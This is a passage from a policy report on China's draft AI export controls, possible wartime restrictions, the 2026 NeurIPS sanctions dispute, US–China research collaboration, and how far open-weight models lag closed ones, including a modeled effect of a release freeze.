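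General models cause a similar difficulty. Many can find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, although their developers did not build them specifically for either task. If officials treated those abilities as listed technologies, they could ban the release of almost any strong model, which is probably not the intention. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's new weights were available for download within days of the draft.

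The top-ten threshold would move with every major release. A laboratory might not know whether its model qualified until outsiders had tested it, and by then the weights would be public.

The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. But posting the first paper to describe a restricted training method might itself be an export, because the method is not yet public. The Chinese announcement contains no counterpart to the American exclusion for fundamental research. Officials could reasonably treat a paper like an open-source release and license it automatically, but a ministry that wanted to stop a particular paper could use the lack of an exclusion for first publication to do so.

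The exclusion for public technology probably does not cover everything used to develop a public model. DeepSeek has published V4-Pro's weights, but a foreign company that wanted to buy unpublished training code or hire DeepSeek to explain its methods would be asking for something that is not yet public.

The consultation closed on November 15, and final rules do not seem to have followed by early December. The previous revision took more than six months. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates its consultation to January 2, 2025, and the ministries' *Announcement No. 28* (2025) brought the result into force on July 15, the day it was published. The registration duty lasts until the final AI rules arrive, which at the same pace would be in late April 2027.

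### Xi's speech and the talks in July

On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with some observers who took Xi's remark as a firm commitment to open weights. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed.

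At the same time, the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about tighter controls, according to a Financial Times report of July 21 cited in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from the same month that the talks covered possible limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

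Yuyuan Tantian says that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and were already working on it when Xi spoke, so the speech and the October draft were probably parts of one policy. The account also says that officials adjusted some of the AI items after companies raised concerns. The published draft exempts access through online services, so officials seem to have dropped or postponed any July proposal to limit it.

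### Preparing to close, or staying open

People who think Beijing is preparing to close off its AI technology can point to Manus, a Chinese startup that developed an AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the deal, even though Manus had moved abroad, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

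The government also learns about strong models through registration, sometimes before their release. If officials later decided to stop open releases, they could use the existing system by requiring an ordinary license instead of the automatic one and then refusing to grant it.

But the current rules suggest that the government does not want to end open releases soon, since it promises them automatic licenses and advertises how quickly DeepSeek and MiniMax got through the process. The draft is stricter about private sales and foreign takeovers, which give one foreign company an advantage, than about releases that everybody can use.

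Openness has also served China well. Webster argues that it put Chinese models into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and helped startups attract money and staff. It also eases the effects of US chip controls. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to both train new models and serve many users, but users who download the weights supply their own chips. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices.

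Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to end China's policy of tolerating open weights, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests might end it. Officials evidently considered the models released so far an acceptable risk, and a US–British assessment found recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. That reason for tolerating open weights will weaken as the models improve, whether or not there is a war.

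### Powers for wartime

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means." The quickest way would be for officials to tell the companies directly. Few would refuse, because Chinese AI companies depend on officials for permission to offer services to the public and often for computing power and contracts. The instruction would not need to be public, and foreigners might notice only that the releases had stopped.

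More formally, the ministries could move frontier models to the banned list, effective the same day. They could also copy the commerce ministry's *Announcement No. 62* (2025), which required licenses for exporting know-how about rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. The rule covered design drawings, process settings and simulation data, and applied to companies, Chinese citizens and everyone inside China. It even restricted services that were not otherwise controlled if the provider knew they would substantially help rare-earth production abroad. Beijing suspended the measure the following month during a trade truce with Washington. A similar rule for AI could make it illegal for an engineer to advise a foreign laboratory on training models.

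China's state secrets law, which the legislature revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as military and diplomatic matters. Officials could probably apply it to a private laboratory's methods by designating them as secret or by giving the laboratory military work. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that concern national security but are not formally secret. A Chinese company, unlike an American one, would have very little chance of getting a court to block a secrecy order during a war.

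These laws also restrict movement. People with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, including for a period after they leave their jobs. The government can also bar citizens from leaving if it considers them a danger to national security. In AI, restrictions began with informal pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. Scientific associations can also discourage researchers from attending a foreign conference, as in the 2026 boycott of NeurIPS.

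Once the government orders a mobilization, the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows it to requisition civilian property and direct companies to do defense work. It could use these powers to take over data centers and assign their staff to military projects.

### Which motives for openness would survive

A war would probably make the shortage of chips a stronger reason to release weights. It could cut China off from most foreign chips, and the armed forces would claim many of those already in the country. Chinese companies would then struggle to serve foreign users online, and an enemy could block or disrupt the connections. Weights that people in Brazil or Indonesia had already downloaded would keep working on local hardware.

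In a war, China would still want influence in third countries, perhaps more than before, because both sides would be competing for their support. The draft already promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes. Beijing might share models privately with friendly members instead of publishing them, although weights sent to dozens of governments would probably leak.

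Commercial motives for releasing open weights would mostly disappear. Sanctions would cut startups off from many foreign investors and customers, and the Chinese state would probably replace some of that money with contracts for secret work. Prestige would become a weaker motive too. DeepSeek's releases showed that China was closer to the American frontier than most people thought, but a government at war might prefer its enemy to underestimate it.

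Publishing weights would also pose a military risk to China. American forces could run a Chinese model themselves, or find inputs that make it fail and use them against Chinese agencies that rely on it. The risk is greatest for the newest models and small for old ones that American models have long surpassed. Beijing would therefore probably keep its strongest models secret in a war while continuing to release older or smaller ones.

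## Conferences and US–China co-authorship

In March 2026 NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, published a handbook that appeared to bar Huawei, SenseTime and many other Chinese organizations from submitting papers. Within four days, two of China's main scientific societies had turned against the conference, and the organizers had apologized and narrowed the rule. The restriction came from a misunderstanding between the organizers and their lawyers, and the US government does not appear to have asked for it.

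### The handbook and the boycott

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in San Diego, so it has to obey US sanctions. Its handbook, released on March 23, said it could not provide "services," including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organization. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which covers several lists with very different restrictions. The strictest, the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), bars Americans from any dealings with the people and organizations on it. Another mainly forbids Americans to invest in companies that the US government connects with the Chinese military, including Huawei, SenseTime and the chipmaker SMIC. That list does not stop Americans from reviewing these companies' papers.

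On March 25 the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists, said it would no longer fund travel to the conference. CAST's *Statement* (2026) added that applicants for CAST projects could not list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements. But Chinese societies could still evaluate those papers and recognize their influence.

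The organizers apologized that day. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link covered much more than the law required and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team. But CAST kept its policy. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a Chinese scientist who said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. National bodies had also begun asking the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how the conferences could become more competitive.

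Chinese scientists still take part in NeurIPS. The 2026 meeting runs from December 6 to 12 in Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. One of its tutorial chairs is from Peking University, and one of its main speakers is Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 Spans Three Continents for the First Time* (2026) reports that Liu is the first person employed at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

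### What sanctions law requires of a conference

The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, refuses submissions only from SDNs and from people the foundation reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with one. It expressly accepts institutions that OFAC lists in other categories. (The page places OFAC in the State Department, which suggests how unfamiliar this law is to people who run conferences.)

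Even the narrower rule may go further than it has to. Lawyers have argued for decades about how much an American editor can help a sanctioned author under the sanctions exemption for informational materials. OFAC once held that journals needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. It reversed that position in 2004 after a dispute with the engineers' association IEEE, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. OFAC then allowed ordinary peer review and copyediting, but rewriting a paper or becoming its co-author could still count as a forbidden service.

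Organizers have good reason to be cautious, because civil penalties can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars per violation and apply even to honest mistakes. After the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, IEEE overreacted by barring the company's employees from refereeing papers. It lifted the ban within days, after Chinese protests and reassurance from the U.S. government. A conference run by volunteers will often exclude more people than the law requires, and in a war it would have less time to get advice and less reason to expect leniency.

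The SDN rule as written already excludes papers from Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow that MIT helped to found, because the Treasury put it on the SDN list in August 2022. The Treasury had not put any Chinese university on that list by March 2026, but it could add dozens in a single day. Holding NeurIPS abroad would do little to help, since the rule applies to the foundation wherever the conference is held. Some researchers proposed moving the foundation out of the United States.

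### China's share of papers and authors

China's societies had leverage because NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers as authors and referees. It received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, and it recruits most of its referees from the people who write such papers. If a third of those referees refused to review, the rest could not handle the workload.

China's share of papers depends heavily on how they are counted. A 2026 analysis by The Economist found that 2,152 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had lead authors based in China and 1,810 had lead authors based in the United States. It was the first year in which China came out ahead. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports a count by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy for ICLR 2026, another leading machine learning conference. Mainland China was well ahead when each institution got full credit for every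 paper on which it appeared, so that a paper by three Beijing universities and Stanford counted three times for China and once for the United States. The two countries were almost level when Lopushanskyy split the credit for each paper among its institutions.

AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) separates posters, which most accepted authors present, from talks, which are reserved for about 4% of papers. China led in posters and the United States in talks.

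| What the figure measures | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of NeurIPS 2025 papers by country of lead author | 2,152 | 1,810 | The Economist |
| Share of NeurIPS 2025 researchers by workplace, from a sample of 600 papers | 37% | 32% | The Economist |
| Share of ICLR 2026 papers among the top 50 institutions, full credit to each | 44% | 32% | South China Morning Post |
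| Share of ICLR 2026 papers, credit split among institutions | 28.1% | 28.3% | South China Morning Post |
| Share of affiliations on ICLR 2026 posters | about 40% | about 30% | AI World |
| Share of affiliations on ICLR 2026 talks | about 30% | about 40% | AI World |

The United States and China each appear to produce about a third of the work at these conferences. These shares are a weaker measure of frontier research. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while much of America's best talent works at companies that publish little.

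The boycott does not prove that Chinese societies can make a conference do what they want. NeurIPS gave up a restriction the law had never required, so it lost little by yielding. The societies may also have less control over their members than the speed of the apology implies. Earlier in 2026, the China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of IJCAI, an older AI conference, from A to B. Chinese universities use these ratings in deciding promotions, yet Chinese researchers still sent IJCAI more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of all submissions, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 in Review*.

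Visas had a more visible effect on attendance. When the conference met in Bremen, Germany, in August, 669 people from China had registered, 26% of the total, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese attendees. Bo An, an organizer, said that German visa officers in Guangzhou had turned many applicants away. The conference still included 541 accepted papers from China.

### Joint papers

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 NeurIPS 2025 papers it examined, or about 2.7%, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions.

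Broader databases count many more joint papers because they include thousands of journals and lesser conferences. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) reported 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, five times the number in 2010. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), using data from Georgetown University, reported more than 46,000 over a decade. By both measures, the two countries wrote more AI papers together than any other pair.

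The trend has probably reversed since then. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. Her finding can be consistent with the Stanford count, because the databases differ and because the share of joint papers can fall while their number rises in a growing field.

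*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers, matched joint papers with similar ones from each country alone and found that the joint papers had more impact. Matching can't fully account for differences between the scientists, since those who find partners in the other country tend to be well connected and good at their work. Losing the joint papers would hurt, but they make up 3% of the papers at a leading conference, so their loss could not by itself slow the field much.

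The two countries are much more closely tied by researchers who move from China to the United States. In The Economist's NeurIPS sample, about 35% of authors at American institutions had first degrees from China, the same share as had them from the United States. Of the Chinese-born authors working in America in 2019, 87% were still there in 2025. But the supply of new ones is shrinking. In 2019, about a third of authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China; by 2025, 68% had. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that the United States was keeping the Chinese AI researchers it already had but seemed to be attracting fewer new ones.

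### What earlier tension did to research

Economists have studied a milder version of the break that a war would bring. In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage under which it also charged some professors over undisclosed Chinese grants or jobs. Several of the best-known cases collapsed, and the department closed the program in February 2022. In the same period the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, investigated scientists over their foreign ties.

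*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after US–China tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who did were 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6% relative to their colleagues. Researchers in China cited American work much less, but their average output did not fall, and Americans cited Chinese work as much as before.

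Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH investigations using the publications of about 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborated with people in China to those whose foreign partners were elsewhere, a sensible comparison because both groups were used to international collaboration. Those with Chinese partners became less productive after 2018, especially when papers were weighted by citations. The drop was larger in fields that had depended more on NIH money and on joint work with China.

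Research in China suffered too. Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans published lower-quality papers and had less distinguished co-authors after the China Initiative began. The effect was strongest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. This is compatible with Flynn and colleagues' result for the average Chinese researcher, because the average researcher had not worked with Americans.

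Fear spread well beyond the people the government investigated. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, but the behavior of applicants and universities was consistent with the survey. A computer science professor told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find, and Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

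These losses are much smaller than the drop of about a third in papers by American biochemists after the break of 1914, and all of them happened while the two countries were at peace and scientists could legally keep working together. They were also measured mostly in medicine and in science as a whole. In machine learning, Chinese researchers now depend less on American partners than the scientists in these studies did. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, for example, held a foreign degree. But China still seems to gain more than the United States from the exchange of ideas. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford brief on a 2026 study of 1.5 million patents, concludes that China learns more from American AI inventions than the reverse.

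### The San Diego meeting of 1982

The United States has interfered much more directly with conferences. In February 1980 the Commerce Department had the organizers of a small California meeting on magnetic bubble memory, a type of computer storage, withdraw their invitations to Soviet-bloc scientists. A bigger confrontation followed in August 1982. Days before SPIE, a society for optical engineers, opened its annual symposium in San Diego, the Defense Department objected that many of the papers had not gone through its clearance procedures and that Soviet scientists might be in the audience. Authors withdrew more than 100 of about 600 papers, none of which was classified.

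The department could do this because it had paid for much of the work. Authors with military contracts had usually agreed to submit papers for review, and the others had little time to find out whether they were breaking export rules. No court was involved. A wartime government could use the same method on a machine learning conference within a week, although it would affect a smaller share of the papers because companies pay for much of their own research.

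A National Academy of Sciences committee, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying the leakage of technology to the Soviet Union. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, came out that September. The committee, which had access to secret briefings, agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific exchange. Most came through spying and through legal and illegal purchases. The committee thought the United States would be safer staying ahead through open research than trying to hide what it knew.

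The Corson report would have allowed restrictions on university research only where a technology met all of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved methods of production.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
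- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

Much of machine learning would plausibly meet the first three conditions today. The last is the obstacle, because China writes about a third of the leading papers. A war would not change that. The condition could still justify secrecy for a training method known only to one American laboratory, but that would be a much narrower restriction than closing a conference. Even for sensitive work, the committee proposed only that authors send their papers to the funding agency when they sent them to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them.

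The Pentagon was slow to accept this. At another SPIE meeting in 1985, it pushed some unclassified papers into sessions closed to most foreigners. The presidents of twelve scientific and engineering societies then told the defense secretary they would not sponsor such sessions again. On September 21, 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Under the directive, if the government needs to control federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, it is supposed to classify that research. Otherwise, it is supposed to not restrict the research unless a statute says differently.

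The White House reaffirmed NSDD-189 after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the export rules that exclude fundamental research reflect the same idea. But the directive has never been tested in a war with a scientific equal. It is only a statement of policy, so a president could revoke it with a signature, and it has always allowed classification. In the first weeks of a war, its main effect might be to make officials choose between classifying a project properly and leaving its researchers free to speak.

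### Russian science after February 2022

The response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine shows which ties Western institutions cut first to punish a country they are not fighting. Germany's main research organizations froze cooperation within two days, and MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech. The International Mathematical Union moved its July 2022 congress, planned for St. Petersburg, online. That June, the White House told federal agencies to wind down projects with Russian government institutions but did not forbid individual scientists from working together.

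Publishing changed less. Several large publishers stopped selling subscriptions to Russian institutions, but nearly all journals continued to accept papers by Russians, and the few editors who refused them drew strong criticism. The Russian government suspended its requirement that scientists publish in journals listed in the main Western databases. CAST took a similar but smaller step in 2026 when it stopped giving credit for NeurIPS papers.

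CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took nearly three years to end its cooperation agreement with Russia. Its council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 but let the agreement run until it expired on November 30, 2024, because Russian groups had built and still maintained parts of the detectors. About 500 people affiliated with Russian institutions then lost access, except those who had moved to institutions elsewhere. CERN kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, which angered Ukraine.

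The experiments at CERN's main accelerator also stopped publishing in journals for about a year because their members could not agree on whether to list Russian institutions beside Ukrainian ones. They continued to post their results as preprints, so physicists could read them on time. Eventually they agreed to leave out the institutions' names. A dispute that stops journal publication may hardly affect what specialists know, at least in fields where researchers read preprints first, such as particle physics and machine learning.

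A US–China war could bring harsher restrictions than Russian scientists faced, because Western countries were not fighting Russia themselves and the people who decided on those restrictions often tried to spare individual scientists. But Russia was also a small part of most fields, so cutting it off did little damage to them. A machine learning conference that lost its Chinese authors would lose about a third of its papers, and its organizers would try hard to avoid that for as long as the law let them choose.

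### What would stop and what might continue

Travel would almost certainly end first. A US president can suspend the entry of groups of foreigners by proclamation, as Trump did with travelers from China in January 2020 and with some Chinese graduate students with military links that May. China can stop its own researchers from leaving. Universities would probably end joint projects within weeks, as German universities did with Russia in 2022, though few government grants remain to be canceled. When the two countries renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI.

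American conferences would probably lose most mainland Chinese papers next, either because the Treasury sanctioned the major universities or because Beijing told researchers to stay away. China could then expand its own conferences. Each side would have fewer referees from the other and fewer chances to learn in conversation why a published method had failed for everyone who tried it. The number of joint papers would fall more slowly, since some would already be finished.

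Reading would be much harder to stop. An American can download a preprint from Shanghai without dealing with anyone on a sanctions list, and if the websites were blocked, an intelligence agency could download papers for everyone else. Each side would have a stronger reason to read what the other released. Authors and their governments would determine whether there was anything useful to read. Academics would want to keep posting for credit and jobs, and probably would for a while in areas that officials considered harmless.

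The hardest decision for Washington would be whether to let Chinese-born researchers already in the United States do sensitive work. Excluding them all would hurt American laboratories far more than losing joint papers. The country faced a similar choice with Enrico Fermi, who was legally an enemy alien for the first ten months after the United States went to war with Italy and needed permission to travel while he was preparing the first nuclear reactor. Officials trusted Fermi because he had fled a fascist government and they had no one as good. US officials might make similar exceptions for a few famous AI researchers, but they would be less likely to do so for thousands of students and engineers, many of whom have parents in China whom Beijing could threaten.

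## Open-weight models and the effect of a release freeze

Even if Chinese and American researchers stopped meeting and writing papers together, each side could still download the other's open-weight models. A release freeze would end that for new models. In 2026 the best open models were mostly Chinese and roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a freeze by the United States alone would change little. A freeze by both countries would probably leave universities, start-ups and third countries much further behind within a year, while hardly slowing the leading closed laboratories.

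### How researchers measure the frontier lag

The simplest way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between their releases. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag in months can be short even when the gap in ability is large, if closed models have just improved sharply.

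The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index and measures how far behind the best open model is on each day of a period. From January to late May 2026, the lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to 2025. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag was six months.

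Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test open models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber tasks and overall. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the newest cyber estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. It covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

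| Source and date | What the tests covered | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Many general benchmarks | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
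| Mantell and Stewart, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI found that open models have a shorter lag in cyber than overall, while Epoch's figures suggest a longer one, though the two sources cover different models and months. The evidence is therefore too mixed to establish firmly whether open models are further behind or closer there than they are overall.

The length of the task seems to matter more. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Its main long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

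The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the benchmark. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder toward the public ones. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, open models struggled even with the well-defined ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for every period, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the best open and closed models get nearly everything right on an old test, it can no longer show a gap between them.

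In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its July figures couldn't predict whether open models would follow. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's new model well behind. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It gained full control of the target software in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. By October GLM-5.3 had closed most of that distance. It scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, but the newest closed models had reached 171.

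All of these estimates count from public release, so they miss closed models that a company has finished but not released. Epoch gives this as a reason its figure may be too low. The omission would matter more in a war, because a government could use unreleased models that the public could not.

### Who would stop, and who would lose

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers releasing capable systems with open weights. The best-known families are Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek's models. American developers also release open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. The start-up Thinking Machines released a large open model, Inkling, in July, according to Tunguz (2026). In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and gpt-oss-120b, released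 in August 2025, scored 141.

| Who freezes | New releases that stop | New releases that continue | Who probably loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | gpt-oss, Gemma, Inkling | Kimi, GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral | American open-weight start-ups, and users who can't accept Chinese models |
| China alone | Kimi, GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek | American models, Mistral | Start-ups and third-country projects that rely on cheap Chinese models |
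| Both | All of the American and Chinese families | Mistral and others from third countries | Academics, safety researchers, and countries without a frontier laboratory |

If the United States alone stopped releasing open weights, the frontier lag would barely change, because the best open models would still come from China. Companies such as Reflection and Poolside would lose their main product, and American universities would have to choose between old American weights and new Chinese ones. A wartime government might well ban the Chinese ones at home. Developers abroad would have even more reason to build on Chinese models, although the freeze was meant to weaken China.

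A freeze by China alone would hurt more people. The lag behind closed models would grow to that of the best American or European open model. In Epoch's May data, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model from January 2025, which would make the lag about 16 months. The lag would probably be shorter today because Inkling and other models have come out since then.

A release freeze would also cut off the supply of new models at low prices. AISI's long cyber test cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. A start-up whose product depends on prices like these could keep running the old weights, but it couldn't get better ones for the same money. American developers might partly fill the gap, since they would have almost no competition.

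If both countries stopped releasing weights, safety researchers would have the hardest time finding a substitute. With a model's weights, they can inspect and change its internal calculations and retrain it to see what happens, none of which they can do by sending questions to a server. AISI says some of its own safety research needs access to weights. Such work could continue on models released before the freeze, but the findings may not hold for a newer model that works alone for ten times as long. Companies could let vetted researchers examine new models on secure premises, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that few people would get in and that they couldn't publish everything they learned.

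### An illustrative one-year freeze

A simple calculation illustrates, but does not forecast, how quickly a total freeze could matter. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon," the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely about software. If open models are *L* months behind, the frontier's time horizon is 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as theirs.

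With a lag of six months, that factor is about 3.2. If every country then stops releasing weights, the lag grows by one month each month and reaches 18 months after a year, which is exactly five doublings, or a factor of 32. The table starts from 27 hours, METR's best result for public models in November.

| Time since the freeze | Lag | Closed frontier | Best open model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
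| Start | 6 months | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 86 hours | 8.5 hours | 10 |
| 12 months | 18 months | 272 hours | 8.5 hours | 32 |

The final ratio depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting lag. A year's freeze multiplies the ratio by about ten whatever the starting lag, so lags of four and seven months would lead to final ratios of roughly 22 and 39. If the doubling time were 7.2 months, the final ratio would be under six.

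*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), helps show how far the 3.6-month figure can be trusted. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifted every model's horizon by the same factor would not change the ratio between open and closed models.

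A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than the trend implied. If Naam is right, the hours in the table are far too high for messy research, and the ratio for such research would be well below 32.

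The example also assumes that the frontier keeps advancing at the same pace during the freeze, that nobody steals or leaks new weights, and that further training doesn't improve the old ones. I think the last assumption is the weakest. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model to reason, and on Epoch's index the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142 and V3 scores 133. That nine-point gain is about as large as the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. People with old weights could find a similar improvement, especially if papers kept appearing. But they would have to share it as code or instructions, because posting the improved weights would break the freeze.

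### Whether a freeze would slow the frontier

Closed developers gain from open releases. They can read the technical report, inspect the design, try the model out, and use what thousands of outsiders learn by analyzing it. DeepSeek's published methods were as useful to OpenAI as to anyone else. Closed developers would keep much of this benefit under a freeze that covered only weights, because papers could still describe the methods.

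Open releases also put pressure on prices. Cloutier and colleagues say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, and investors worry that good open models at a fraction of the cost will ruin the closed companies' profit margins. A freeze would relieve that pressure, but it's hard to say whether this would speed up or slow down the closed companies, which would have more money for chips but less reason to hurry. In a war, with a government customer demanding results, the extra money would probably matter more.

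Open developers gain from closed models through distillation. A release freeze wouldn't stop this, since a Chinese company could keep distilling American models without releasing the results. Distillation would stop if American companies managed to cut off Chinese users, which they would surely try to do in a war. Open models might then fall behind even without a freeze.

Open developers depend on closed developers more than the reverse, because they use closed models to catch up. Closed developers get useful ideas from open work, along with some unwelcome competition. Progress at the frontier seems to depend mostly on computing power, so a freeze only on releasing weights would probably slow it very little at first.

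A release freeze might speed up AI development by making each side more afraid of the other. American officials can now download a new Chinese model and measure its capabilities within weeks, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. After a freeze they would have to guess, and officials in a war tend to overestimate the enemy's capabilities.

### The case for a freeze and the case against

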